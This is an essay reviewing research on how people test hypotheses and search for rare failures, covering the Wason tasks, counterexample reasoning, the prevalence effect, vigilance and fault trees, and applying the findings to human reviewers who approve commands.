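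Outside the laboratory, a tester doesn't know which row of the table she is in, but Klayman and Ha show that she can still make a sensible guess. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 commands are harmful, and a reviewer's rule of thumb flags 100 commands, 60 of them correctly. The rule then flags 40 harmless commands and misses 40 harmful ones. If she closely examines a flagged command, which is a positive test of her rule, she has a 40% chance of finding a mistake. If she examines one of the 900 unflagged commands, the chance is 4.4%.

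The positive test is nine times as likely to refute the hypothesis here because harmful commands are rare. If a hypothesis and the true rule each pick out about a share b of all cases, a positive test is (1 − b)/b times as likely as a negative test to refute the hypothesis. Klayman and Ha think most things people try to predict are rare, so the habit of using positive tests usually works well.

Positive testing works less well for this reviewer. It may be the most likely way to find some mistake, but it can only reveal harmless commands that she flagged. The dangerous errors are the 40 harmful commands among the 900 she didn't flag, and she would have to examine about 22 unflagged commands to find one. Klayman and Ha make the same point about contagious disease, where missing a case is worse than treating a healthy person, so it makes sense to re-examine people who tested negative.

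### Is it reasonable to turn the 2?

*On selecting evidence to test hypotheses*, a supplement to the meta-analysis, describes 16 theories of the selection task. Two of them include a defence of people who get the task wrong.

Oaksford and Chater treat each card as an experiment and ask how much one can expect to learn from it. In their example, the hypothesis is that eating tripe makes people feel sick, and the cards become four people one could interview: one who has eaten tripe, one who hasn't, one who feels sick and one who feels well. The person who feels well corresponds to the 7, because he would refute the hypothesis if he had eaten tripe.

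Oaksford and Chater compare this hypothesis with a single rival, that eating tripe and feeling sick are unrelated. They value an interview by how much it should reduce uncertainty about which hypothesis is right. Suppose that one person in ten eats tripe, that one in ten of the others feels sick anyway, and that the two hypotheses start out equally likely. Interviewing the tripe eater is then worth 0.76 bits under their formulas, where 1 bit would settle the matter. Interviewing the sick person is worth 0.16 bits, the well person 0.05 bits, and the person who doesn't eat tripe nothing.

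People favour the cards in the same order. In the experiment with 351 participants, 69% chose the equivalent of the A, 49% the 2, 26% the 7 and 19% the K. Interviewing the well person is of so little use because it will probably reveal nothing. Even if tripe is harmless, only one well person in ten has eaten it.

This depends on what Oaksford and Chater call the rarity assumption, that the things people form hypotheses about are uncommon. If half of all people ate tripe and half of the others felt sick, checking the well person would give 0.31 bits of information and checking the sick person 0.02. Oaksford and Chater argue that most properties are in fact rare, and they admit that the choices are rational only to the extent that this is true.

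It also depends on the rival hypothesis, which matters more for anyone who wants to know whether something ever fails. She is usually comparing "this always works" with something like "this works 99 times in 100", rather than with "whether it works is pure chance". With that rival and the original figures for tripe, checking the well person is more than a hundred times as informative as checking the sick person, though either check gives almost no information and the tripe eater is still the best choice. The habit that Oaksford and Chater defend is a good way to find out whether two things are connected at all, but a poor way to find rare exceptions to a connection that nearly always holds.

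Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto proposed a different defence in 1995. They argued that the selection task mostly measures how people understand the rule. On their account, people draw consequences from a sentence until it seems relevant enough, then pick the cards that bear on those consequences. "If there is a vowel, there is an even number" readily suggests that the A has an even number on its back, or that there are cards with both a vowel and an even number, so people turn the A, or the A and the 2. They turn the 7 if they take the sentence to mean that no card has a vowel and an odd number, but nothing in the usual version of the task prompts that reading.

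The account implies that the task can be made easy by choosing a rule whose exceptions are easy to think of and worth knowing about. For example, if an official responds to a rumour about uninsured drivers by saying that everyone who drives has insurance, listeners will think at once of drivers without it. On this view, people neglect the 7 because the exception never came to mind, not because they dislike refutation.

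### "Must she be playing?"

People who fail either of Wason's tasks may have misunderstood what would count as evidence. In *A Model Theory of Modal Reasoning*, Johnson-Laird and Bell (1997) tested more directly whether people find it easier to handle one counterexample than to check every case, using questions about what is possible and what is necessary.

The theory of mental models holds that people reason by imagining the situations that fit the information they have. One such situation is enough to show that something is possible, or that it isn't necessary. To show that something is necessary or impossible, a person has to check all of them. If the theory is right, people should find it easier to answer yes than no when asked whether something can happen, and easier to answer no than yes when asked whether it must.

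In one experiment, 20 students looked at maps and judged whether it was possible, or necessary, to pass a certain landmark on the way from one place to another. In a second, another 20 read descriptions of a one-on-one basketball game, such as this one about four people, only two of whom are playing:

- If Allan is in the game, then Betsy is in.
- If Carla is in the game, then David is out.

The three allowed pairs are Betsy and Carla, Betsy and David, and Allan and Betsy. Betsy is in all of them, so she must be playing. Swapping "in" and "out" throughout changes the allowed pairs to Carla and David, Allan and David, and Allan and Carla. Any one of these pairs shows that Betsy needn't be playing, but it takes all three to show that she can't be.

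| Correct answer | Maps: average time | Basketball: share correct | Basketball: average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 5.1 s | 91% | 18.0 s |
| Not possible | 10.1 s | 65% | 22.3 s |
| Necessary | 9.3 s | 71% | 25.6 s |
| Not necessary | 8.3 s | 81% | 22.7 s |

(The times are for correct answers only.)

All 20 students in the map experiment showed the predicted pattern. Johnson-Laird and Bell regard this as almost self-evident, since a person can stop looking as soon as she finds a suitable route. Maps with four routes took no longer than maps with two, which fits less well, because someone who checked every route should have needed more time with four.

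The basketball experiment is the better test because the students had to work out the possible games for themselves. They were right about "not necessary" 81% of the time and about "necessary" 71% of the time. Of the 20 students, 14 were more accurate on "not necessary", one was more accurate on "necessary" and five showed no difference. The 10-point difference may understate the gap, because anyone who guesses will be right half the time. If every student either worked out the answer or guessed without favouring yes or no, they worked it out 62% of the time for "not necessary" and 42% of the time for "necessary".

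This experiment supports the popular view that people handle a single counterexample better than a claim about every case, but its counterexamples were about as easy to find as they could be. In the swapped problem Betsy isn't in any of the allowed pairs, so any legal game the student thinks of is a counterexample. Even so, the students got about one in five of the "not necessary" questions wrong. A reviewer looking for the one setting in a thousand that makes a command fail has a much harder search.

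Evans, Handley and colleagues (1999), in *Reasoning about necessity and possibility*, tested the theory with syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two statements about groups. People accepted more conclusions as possible than as necessary, which agrees with the theory. They also accepted certain invalid conclusions as necessary about as often as valid ones. These invalid conclusions held in the situation people were likely to imagine first, but people could have found a counterexample by imagining another.

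### Using a counterexample and going to look for one

Psychologists of reasoning disagree about whether people search for counterexamples at all, and Neth and Johnson-Laird call this a major point of contention in *The Search for Counterexamples in Human Reasoning* (1999). Some theorists think that the mind applies rules of inference, and that people judge an argument invalid when they fail to derive its conclusion. Neth and Johnson-Laird object that someone who reasons this way can never be sure she has tried every derivation. A tester whose run finds no failures has the same problem, because she can't be sure she has tried every test that might fail.

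Johnson-Laird and Hasson (2003) provide the best evidence that people use counterexamples. In *Counterexamples in sentential reasoning*, they gave people inferences built from words like "if" and "or" and asked them to justify their verdicts. An example of an invalid inference would be "If the pump is on, the light is on. The light is on. So the pump is on." A counterexample is a situation in which the light is on and the pump is off. When people rejected invalid inferences, they used counterexamples more often than any other strategy. They did so more when the conclusion was compatible with the premises, as in the pump example, than when it contradicted them. That makes sense, because someone who spots a contradiction can point to it instead.

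Asking people for reasons might itself have made them think of counterexamples. In a further experiment, Johnson-Laird and Hasson compared people who wrote justifications with people who didn't and found no reliable difference in their results. This suggests that writing justifications had little effect on people's verdicts, but it is weaker evidence about how they reached those verdicts, because the people who wrote nothing left no record of their reasoning.

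Newstead, Handley and Buck (1999), in *Falsifying mental models*, looked for evidence that people search for counterexamples and found none. They used some syllogisms whose premises fit only one kind of situation and others whose premises fit several. Suppose some of the tenants are musicians and some musicians are left-handed. It doesn't follow that some of the tenants are left-handed, tempting as that conclusion is, because the left-handed musicians may all live elsewhere. Someone who tries to refute her first conclusion should consider more situations when the premises allow more.

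In one experiment, Newstead and colleagues asked people which alternative conclusions they had considered. In three others, they had people draw diagrams that fitted the premises. People produced no more alternatives for syllogisms that allowed several situations than for those that allowed one, and people who produced more alternatives were not more accurate overall. People may imagine situations that they don't draw or report, so these results don't prove that nobody searches. But all four experiments gave the same result across both methods, and it fits what Evans and colleagues found.

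The two sets of findings are compatible because the tasks differ. Johnson-Laird and Hasson's participants judged whether someone else's conclusion followed, while Newstead and colleagues examined whether people try to overturn their own conclusions. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989) reports a similar difference among undergraduates, who consistently tried to disconfirm hypotheses they only had to assess but reasoned differently when they also had to come up with them, as in the 2-4-6 task.

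The evidence suggests that most people seem able to use a counterexample but look for one less often, especially when their own idea already fits everything they have seen. The student who tried 1, 4, 9 saw straight away what it meant. In versions of the selection task that give people feedback on their choices, they switch from examples of the rule to potential counterexamples, according to Khemlani's summary. Someone who approves another person's work has the advantage that the conclusion isn't hers. But she usually doesn't have to justify a yes, and once she has pictured the work going well, she has her own idea that fits what she has seen.

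## Does telling people to look for counterexamples help?

Most people can use a counterexample but seldom look for one. For more than forty years, psychologists have tested whether telling people to look for counterexamples helps, mostly with the 2-4-6 task. The instruction usually changes which numbers people try, but it only sometimes helps them find the rule. Changing the goal of the task, or whose idea people are testing, has often worked better.

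### Instructions to disconfirm

In 1980 Tweney and colleagues told people to try numbers that would break the rule they had in mind. Someone who thinks the rule is "three equal numbers", for instance, should try 5, 7, 9, because she would be wrong if those numbers fit the real rule. Garavan, Doherty and Mynatt report in *When Falsification Fails* that people made more such tests but found the rule no more often. Teaching them to consider several hypotheses at once didn't help either.

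Gorman and Gorman (1984), in *A Comparison of Disconfirmatory, Confirmatory and Control Strategies on Wason's 2-4-6 Task*, got a better result from similar advice. Participants told to disconfirm their guesses solved the task significantly more often than those told to confirm them or given no strategy. Gorman and Gorman think the crucial difference from earlier studies was that they didn't tell anyone whether a guess was right until the experiment was over. In the earlier studies, people given no strategy could find out a rule was wrong just by announcing it, which a reviewer usually can't do.

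The advice also seemed to work for groups. In the card game in *How disconfirmatory, confirmatory and combined strategies affect group problem solving* (1984), players had to discover which cards a hidden rule allowed. Groups told to play cards they expected to be wrong solved 72% of the problems, compared with 25% for groups told to play cards they expected to be right and 50% for groups that combined the strategies. Some of the gap between 72% and 25% may exist because the advice to confirm hurt performance.

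The advantage disappeared in a follow-up, *How the possibility of error affects falsification*, in which groups of four knew that up to 20% of the answers they received might be wrong. A likely reason is that one unexpected answer, like a reported failure that nobody can reproduce, may be a mistake, so it no longer proves a hypothesis wrong.

Even with reliable answers, the instruction can fail if counterexamples are rare. Gorman, Stafford and Gorman (1987), in *Disconfirmation and Dual Hypotheses*, replaced Wason's rule with a broader one, "the three numbers must be different". People told to disconfirm tried more numbers that broke their own hypotheses, but they didn't do significantly better. Almost every sequence fits this rule, so someone who has ruled out the narrower ideas may conclude that any three numbers will do. Only a sequence with a repeated number can refute that, and three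 numbers picked at random from 1 to 100 will include a repeat only about 3% of the time. Someone who believes any three numbers will do also can't follow the advice to try cases that don't fit her hypothesis, because every case fits it. An approver who thinks a command never does harm has the same problem.

Fenna Poletiek questioned whether people can follow the instruction at all. In her 1996 experiment, which Cowley and Byrne (2005) describe in *When Falsification is the Only Path to Truth*, she told some people to try to get their own best guess rejected. In 54% of their tests, they tried numbers that didn't fit their guess but expected the experimenter to say no, which would have supported it. Poletiek concluded that people can't make sense of falsification. That seems too strong, because someone who believes her best guess will naturally expect it to survive, but her test can still refute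 it. If she thinks the numbers must go up in twos and tries 5, 10, 15, she will get a yes, even if she expected a no.

A person's expectation may still affect what she does with the answer to a test. Cowley-Cunningham (2015), in *Hypothesis Falsification in the 2-4-6 Number Sequence Test*, asked 32 students to treat a false rule as their own and told half of them that an opponent was testing it too. Students with an opponent broke the rule in 62% of their tests, compared with 21% for the others. But they mostly expected these tests to support the rule, and they tended to ignore answers that refuted it. Afterwards, 44% of them still endorsed the rule, compared with 62% of those without an opponent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

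In experiments with the four-card selection task, asking people to picture a counterexample, such as a card with a vowel and an odd number, did not help overall. People also had to work out which of the cards in front of them could turn out to be counterexamples, and some who did so still chose the wrong cards.

### Two rules instead of one

Tweney and colleagues had far more success when they changed the goal and told people to discover two rules, one for sequences called Dax and one for sequences called Med. Dax was Wason's original rule, increasing numbers, and Med covered everything else. After each attempt the experimenter answered "Dax" or "Med" instead of yes or no. Garavan and colleagues report that 60% of participants got the Dax rule right at their first announcement, about three times the usual rate. When Gorman and colleagues used "three different numbers" as the Dax rule, 88%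 solved it, compared with 21% in the standard version.

Tweney's participants did this with fewer disconfirming tests than the people he had told to disconfirm. They could keep their habit of positive testing because they now had a second rule to use it on. Someone might think, for example, that Dax sequences go up in twos and Med sequences don't. She tries 1, 4, 9 as another example of Med, and the experimenter says "Dax", which refutes her idea of Dax. Gorman and colleagues observed that looking for examples of Med forced people to test the limits of Dax. This supports the conjecture that asking for failures can work by directing people's usual habits toward more useful cases.

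The second rule also gives away information. Once people know that some sequences are Med, they know that "any three numbers" can't be the Dax rule. A reviewer looking for a failure has no assurance that there is one.

Naming two rules isn't always enough. Gale and Ball gave people 2, 4, 6 as an example of Dax and varied the example of Med. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) gives the success rates as around 75% when the Med example was 6, 4, 2, around 34% when it was 9, 8, 1, and around 20% when it was 4, 4, 4. The sequence 6, 4, 2 is a strong hint because it differs from 2, 4, 6 only in order, which is what the rule is about. Only someone who already knows that order matters can choose it as a hint. An example of a past failure could similarly help a reviewer, but mainly to find failures of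 the same kind.

Rossi and colleagues got a similar improvement without a second rule. They made the rule "decreasing numbers" and presented 2, 4, 6 as a sequence that broke it. People often guessed "ascending odd numbers" and tried sequences such as 3, 5, 7. These were positive tests, but this time the answer was no, because the guess was entirely wrong instead of too narrow. More than half of the participants were right the first time they announced a rule.

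### Thinking in opposites

A hint about the order of the numbers works only for this puzzle, but a general procedure might carry over to other tasks. In *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process*, Branchini, Burro and Bianchi (2023) taught 60 people to name a property of the example, write down its opposite, and test a case with the opposite property. Another 60 people were given the standard task. The training used shapes to avoid mentioning anything relevant to the numbers.

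Everyone had three chances to announce the rule. In the trained group 78% found it, compared with 37% of the untrained group. On the first announcement, 27 trained people were right, compared with 3 of the 60 untrained people. That gap is large partly because the untrained group did poorly even for this task, since 6 of Wason's 29 students were right first time. The trained people who found the rule took longer than the untrained people who did.

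The improvement might have come from studying the example more carefully, so in 2025 Branchini and colleagues added a group of 60 people who listed the example's properties but not their opposites. Only 38% of them found the rule. The success rates for the other two groups were identical to those in 2023, so the 2025 paper shouldn't count as an independent replication.

The 2025 paper also shows which tests made the difference. People trained in opposites tried descending numbers more often and sooner than the others. They didn't try unevenly spaced numbers more often than the other groups, or odd numbers more often than the untrained group, even though those are the tests that can refute "even numbers that go up in twos". A descending sequence such as 6, 4, 2 gets a no, which that hypothesis also predicts, but the no shows that order matters. So the training seems to have helped mainly by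 showing people what the rule depends on, and much less by making them refute their guesses more often.

Nobody in these experiments reviewed code, but the procedure could apply to the command that empties a build folder. One property of the normal case is that the variable holds a folder name. The opposite is an empty variable, which makes the command dangerous. The reviewer still has to think of that property, and will miss the empty variable if they list only the folder's name and the type of files in it. Branchini and colleagues warn against generalising from Wason's task.

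### Other people's ideas

Cowley and Byrne kept the task the same but varied whose hypothesis was being tested. They gave 32 members of the public the false rule "even numbers ascending in twos" to test, and told half of them that it was the hypothesis of someone called Peter and the other half that it was their own.

Of the 16 people who tested Peter's hypothesis, 10 rejected it, compared with 4 of the 16 who tested "their own". Cowley and Byrne call this difference reliable, but the groups were small. If ownership made no difference, an exact test gives about a 7% chance of a gap at least this large in either direction. People testing Peter's hypothesis also expected more of their tests to refute it (32% against 7%), but that difference wasn't reliable. Nobody in the experiment had thought of the hypothesis or had any reason to defend it, so if simply calling it "yours" has an effect, real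 authorship could have a larger one.

In another experiment, Cowley and Byrne told some people both Peter's false hypothesis and the true rule. In this group, 90% of the tests were deliberate refutations, compared with 22% among people who weren't told the true rule, and all 16 people produced at least one. People can therefore construct a counterexample when they know that a claim is false and why. This applies to a programmer writing a test to demonstrate a known bug, but not to a reviewer who doesn't know whether there is a bug.

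Wanting a claim to be false can also help. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, gave some people rules they had reason to dislike, such as one implying that they would die early or one implying that a threatening stereotype was true. These people chose the right cards far more often than people who found the rule harmless or welcome. The motive may work by bringing exceptions to mind, since someone told that one of her traits is linked to early death will immediately think of people with the trait who lived to be old. Similarly, *Utilities in the 2-4-6 Task* reports that people are willing to try number sequences that break their rule, and understand what the answers mean, if this helps them reach a goal.

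People who reject more arguments may simply have become harsher. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) addressed this possibility. Participants gave arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, then evaluated arguments presented as other people's, one of which was really their own. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected it. They rejected their arguments for wrong answers more often than their arguments for right ones, so they had become better at telling good arguments from bad, not merely harsher.

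### Is reasoning for arguing?

To explain this pattern, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber propose in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved for argument, to persuade others and to judge what they say. Someone trying to persuade has little use for objections to her own view. She can start with a weak argument and improve it if anyone objects. A listener has to be more demanding, because accepting a bad argument could harm him. On this account, people search poorly for counterexamples when they work alone because reasoning evolved for exchanges with others.

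The theory fits the results on ownership and motive, but it doesn't easily explain why the opposites training doubled the success rate of people working alone, with nobody to persuade or refute. People reasoning alone may struggle largely because they can't think of a useful case to try. Mercier and Sperber could reply that people needed the training because the search doesn't come naturally. But a simpler possible explanation for the effect of authorship is that someone who has just thought of an idea still has it in mind, while a newcomer may start with a different one. None of these experiments can show what reasoning evolved for, but both explanations support having someone other than the idea's author search for counterexamples.

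### Refuting a rule without finding the right one

Most of these experiments count people as successful only if they discover the true rule. A reviewer has an easier job, because she only has to show that something is wrong. Cowley-Cunningham measured both in an experiment with 48 students, who all tested Peter's false rule. Some of them also learned what another participant, James, believed:

| What students learned about James's hypothesis | Rejected Peter's rule | Found the true rule |
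|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81% | 19% |
| It was "something else" | 81% | 31% |
| It was "any ascending numbers" (the true rule) | 69% | 50% |

With no alternative, four in five students (81%) rejected the false rule, but only one in five could say what the true one was. Even when James's hypothesis was the true rule, half of the students failed to identify it. Rejecting a false rule is the part of the task that a reviewer needs, and the low success rates in the 2-4-6 literature understate how well people can do it. The 81% is probably high, though, because two other groups of 16 tested Peter's rule under the same conditions, and 62% and 56% of them rejected it. Across the three groups, 32 of 48 people rejected the rule. The other third accepted it, although a single sequence such as 1, 4, 9 would have refuted it.

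A counterexample is also of little use to someone who explains it away. Garavan and colleagues describe an experiment by Kevin Dunbar in which 20 people had to work out how certain genes are controlled. Their training had led them to expect that one gene switches another on, but the control actually works by inhibition. The first results that contradicted this expectation came from tests meant to confirm it. The people who found the answer made explaining these results their new goal, while the others stretched the old idea to cover them. At the end, 13 of the 20 still believed the genes worked by activation.

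In complicated situations, telling people to falsify their hypotheses can do harm. Garavan and colleagues gave 20 science students two hours with a simulated universe of 55 objects, some surrounded by invisible fields that deflected moving particles. The students fired particles to try to discover the laws of motion. The half who had learned to generate several hypotheses and try to disprove them did significantly worse than the rest. One of them rightly suspected that something surrounded a white rectangle. To disprove it, he fired a particle through the rectangle from inside the field, where particles aren't deflected, and soon dropped the idea. Garavan and colleagues also thought that the strategy overloaded some students and made them forget that their aim was to understand the universe. It is hard to know which piece of advice did the harm, because the students received both together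 and each group had only ten people. But a reviewer who has to understand an unfamiliar system before she can break it may face the same difficulty.

The rule under test in the 2-4-6 experiments was also nearly always false, so a person who rejected every rule would have looked like an excellent tester. Cowley-Cunningham did give 16 people a true rule without telling them it was true, and all 16 accepted it. This is some evidence that people don't tend to reject true rules, but the experimenter's answers were always correct, so no test could have seemed to refute a true rule. Reviewers of mostly sound work will usually find no failures, however well they search, and they still have to keep searching carefully.

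## Why do people miss rare failures that they do not expect?

Psychologists have studied how well people search for things that are rarely there, and much of this work concerns airport screeners looking for weapons in X-rayed bags and radiologists looking for cancers in scans. These searchers have some advantages over a person reviewing a program, because they know roughly what they are looking for and everything they need to see is in the picture. They still miss many weapons and cancers, and they miss a larger share when these are rare.

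### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in simulated X-rays of luggage. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one image in a hundred contained a tool, they missed 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the *prevalence effect*.

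Experts also miss rare failures. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* (WBUR, 2011) describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 scans in a test session, where half the cases had cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% missed in the clinic. Jeremy Wolfe, one of the researchers, told WBUR that the difference was the important result, and that the 30% didn't measure how good the hospital's radiologists were. Cancer was rarer in the clinic, but the radiologists there also had a day's work to finish and real patients to think about.

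Some of the effect in laboratory tasks comes from motor habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people may press the "no" key too soon after giving that answer many times in a row. This habit is unlikely to explain the hospital result.

Reporting fewer targets when they are rare can also be sensible. The reviewer in the earlier example catches 84% of harmful items and raises a false alarm on 16% of harmless ones. If only 1% of items are harmful, about 95% of her alarms are false. To get as many verdicts right as possible, she would have to raise her criterion for calling an item harmful so far that she missed 90% of the harmful ones. That would be reasonable only if a miss were no worse than a false alarm, but missing a bomb or a cancer is worse.

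### A stricter threshold or a shorter search

Wolfe and Michael Van Wert proposed two causes for the prevalence effect. When targets are rare, people may demand more evidence before they call something a target, and they may stop searching sooner.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons between searches in which about half the displays had a target and searches in which far fewer did. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from other things hardly changed. The true average shift may be lower, because smaller studies reported larger shifts. Fewer than half of the eligible results came with usable data.

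These figures don't show which cause is at work, because someone who stops early will also report fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms. Eye tracking helps separate the two causes. People searching for rare threats in baggage look at fewer objects, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes most misses of rare targets to incomplete searches. It also reports that more than a third of the cancers that radiologists miss are in areas they never looked at, so up to two thirds are in areas they did look at. But *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects early quitting as the explanation when the display is moving.

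People seem to miss rare failures both because they stop looking sooner and because they look at a failure and dismiss it. Stopping sooner probably explains most of the misses in still pictures. A code reviewer might likewise skip a dangerous line, or read it and decide it was fine. Telling her to read everything would help only with the lines she skips.

Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every display whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. An approver probably gets similar feedback whenever a command she has allowed runs without visible trouble.

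Reviewers also look for many kinds of failure, each of which can be much rarer than failures overall. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a phone game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* relates this to mammography, where about 0.5% of cases have cancer but one particular sign appears in fewer than 0.05%. A reviewer who often catches small mistakes may therefore still often miss the rare kind that can delete a database.

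### "I would have seen it"

People have to decide that they have looked enough before they can report that nothing is there. *Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception* (2021) explains that an object that is present sends a signal to the eye, while an absent one sends none, so people have to infer absence from the belief that they would have noticed the object if it had been there. This inference seems to take extra work. In experiments with barely visible stimuli, people take longer to report that there was nothing than that there was something.

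Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, argues that people use a model of their own perception and memory to infer that something is absent. An accurate model lets them judge absence faster and more correctly. Someone who knows that a red dot among blue ones would catch her eye can tell at a glance that there isn't one. But people's behaviour suggests that the model has errors. They seem to overestimate how much attention improves what they can see, and they seem not to know that unfamiliar things attract their attention immediately.

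If people misjudge their own eyesight after a lifetime of using it, they are probably worse at judging what they would notice in a shell script. A reviewer also seldom learns what she missed, so she has little chance to correct her estimate of how much she notices. If that estimate is too high, she will trust her own approvals too much.

### Time on task

Norman Mackworth began the study of long watches after radar operators in the Second World War did worse the longer they worked. He had people watch a pointer for two hours as it moved round a dial in small, regular steps, and report the few times it jumped twice as far. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Later studies found that this decline, called the *vigilance decrement*, can begin within five minutes, according to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*.

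Psychologists still disagree about the cause. The leading theory is that watching is hard work and uses up attention faster than people can restore it. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites evidence that performance falls more steeply in harder tasks, and that lack of sleep seems to make the decline worse. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* adds that the decline is steeper when people have to hold more information in mind. The rival theory is that watching demands so little that people start to respond automatically and their minds wander.

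*A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* tests a theory that combines parts of both, in which people have as much attention as before but lose the control they need to keep it on the task. Vigilance and control declined together, which is consistent with the theory but doesn't show that the loss of control caused the decline in vigilance.

How best to organise a review depends on which theory is right. If reviewers miss failures because they run out of attention, they need shorter sessions and easier judgements, and having to invent failing cases might tire them sooner. But inventing cases might keep them alert if the problem is boredom.

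Mackworth's results don't transfer directly to reading code. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, whereas a scan stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A command that waits for approval is more like a scan, and an agent's activity scrolling past is more like the dial. (The fatigue of people who approve an agent's actions is a subject for a later section.)

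### After the first find

Radiologists have known for more than 50 years that someone who has spotted one abnormality in an image is more likely to overlook another (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021, *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*). The older name for this effect, *satisfaction of search*, comes from the idea that the first find satisfies the searcher, who then stops looking.

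That explanation is disputed. According to *How did I miss that?*, the radiology researcher Kevin Berbaum and his colleagues showed that searchers don't quit quickly. But in *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) had people look for ghostly faces in pictures of natural scenes. Some scenes held an easily visible face, some a faint one and some both. They report evidence that people stopped too soon, so early quitting may contribute to misses in some tasks even if it isn't the general cause.

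Some of the published effect may come from the way researchers calculated it. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, showed that the usual calculation is biased. When they corrected it in two of their own data sets, the effect was no longer significant. The usual calculation can produce an effect where none exists. Suppose a searcher finds each of two targets half the time, and finding one doesn't affect whether she finds the other. She will find both in a quarter of the images and exactly one in half of them. Among the images where she finds at least one, she therefore finds both only a third of the time, which looks worse than her usual half.

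A comparison of how often people find a particular faint target with and without an obvious one beside it avoids this trap.

In principle, satisfaction of search doesn't hurt someone who only has to show that something can fail, because one failure is enough. It matters when a developer fixes the reported failure and assumes the rest is sound.

Reviewers can also miss a failure because they are looking for a different kind. *How did I miss that?* gives the example of a radiologist who looks for pneumonia and misses a cancer. In an experiment modelled on this, people searched for a few specific objects and for anything in certain broad categories. They missed targets from the broad categories much more often than the specific objects. Reviewers looking for anything that could do harm may have the same problem, because that category is very broad.

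### Branches missing from the tree

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) describes the experiment closest to judging that something has no way to fail. Participants saw a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start, with seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". They estimated what share of cases belonged under each branch.

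Other readers saw a tree from which the researchers had removed three branches without saying so. The missing causes then belonged under "all other problems", so a reader who noticed what was missing should have made that category much bigger. The readers of the full tree provide the benchmark:

| | Tree without starting, ignition and vandalism | Tree without battery, fuel and other engine problems |
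|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that readers of the full tree gave the missing branches | 39.0% | 53.3% |
| Share they gave "all other problems" | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| What "all other problems" should therefore be on the shorter tree | 46.8% | 61.1% |
| What readers of the shorter tree gave it | 14.0% | 22.7% |

With the first tree, readers moved only about a sixth of the missing share to "all other problems", and with the second, a little over a quarter. They spread the rest over the branches they could still see. Experienced mechanics did better but still raised "all other problems" by only about half as much as they should have.

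A reviewer who works from an incomplete list would be overconfident in much the same way. Suppose that 10% of items have a flaw and that her list resembles the first short tree. She checks an item for every flaw on the list, makes no mistakes, and finds none. If she thinks the list omits 14% of possible flaws, she will put the remaining chance of a flaw at 1.5%. If it actually omits 46.8%, the chance is 4.9%. Checking the list more carefully won't lower that chance, since she has already checked it without error.

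The readers weren't approving anything, though, and the benchmark was other people's estimates, not garage records. They may also have had decent reasons for their answers. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations: the missing causes didn't come to mind, readers counted them under a remaining branch (for example, a worn starter motor as a battery problem), or readers trusted the tree's makers to include everything important. Russo and Kolzow concluded that the first was a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that uncertainty about where a cause belongs could add to it.

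### Planted targets and other remedies

In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the prevalence effect, including having two people search together and making people respond more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one helped people find more rare targets. In that one, the researchers interrupted the search with bursts of displays in which targets were common, and told people after each of these displays whether they had been right. This also produced more false alarms.

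Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, compared such bursts with planted targets spread through the work. Students looked for a letter T among shapes like the letter L in 250 displays, 10% of which had a T. In one condition, the researchers mixed in another 50 displays that all had a T, and circled the T in red after the student answered. This helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. A single burst of 50 extra displays, half of them with a T, worked about as well.

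Neither method noticeably raised false alarms, and Becker and colleagues conclude that the students had become better at telling targets from other things. But false alarms were so rare that an increase would have been hard to detect. In a later experiment with planted targets, the share of targets found rose from 68% to 76%. Under the standard model, a more lenient criterion alone could produce that gain while raising false alarms from 1% to only 1.8%. A laboratory study could easily miss that increase, but at an airport, screeners would open nearly twice as many harmless bags.

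Eye tracking in the later experiment better supports their conclusion. Students looked at about as many items as before, but started with those that resembled the target the researchers had planted most often. They missed 12.5% of targets because they never looked at them, down from 17.8%. There was no reliable change in how often they looked straight at a target and failed to recognise it.

This guidance also limits how much planted targets help. When students searched for both Ts and Os but every planted target was a T, they found more Ts but no more Os. Planted deletion commands would probably help a reviewer catch deletions but do little to help her catch leaked passwords. Her catch rate for planted failures would also overstate her overall performance, because it would rise while her catch rate for other kinds of failure stayed the same.

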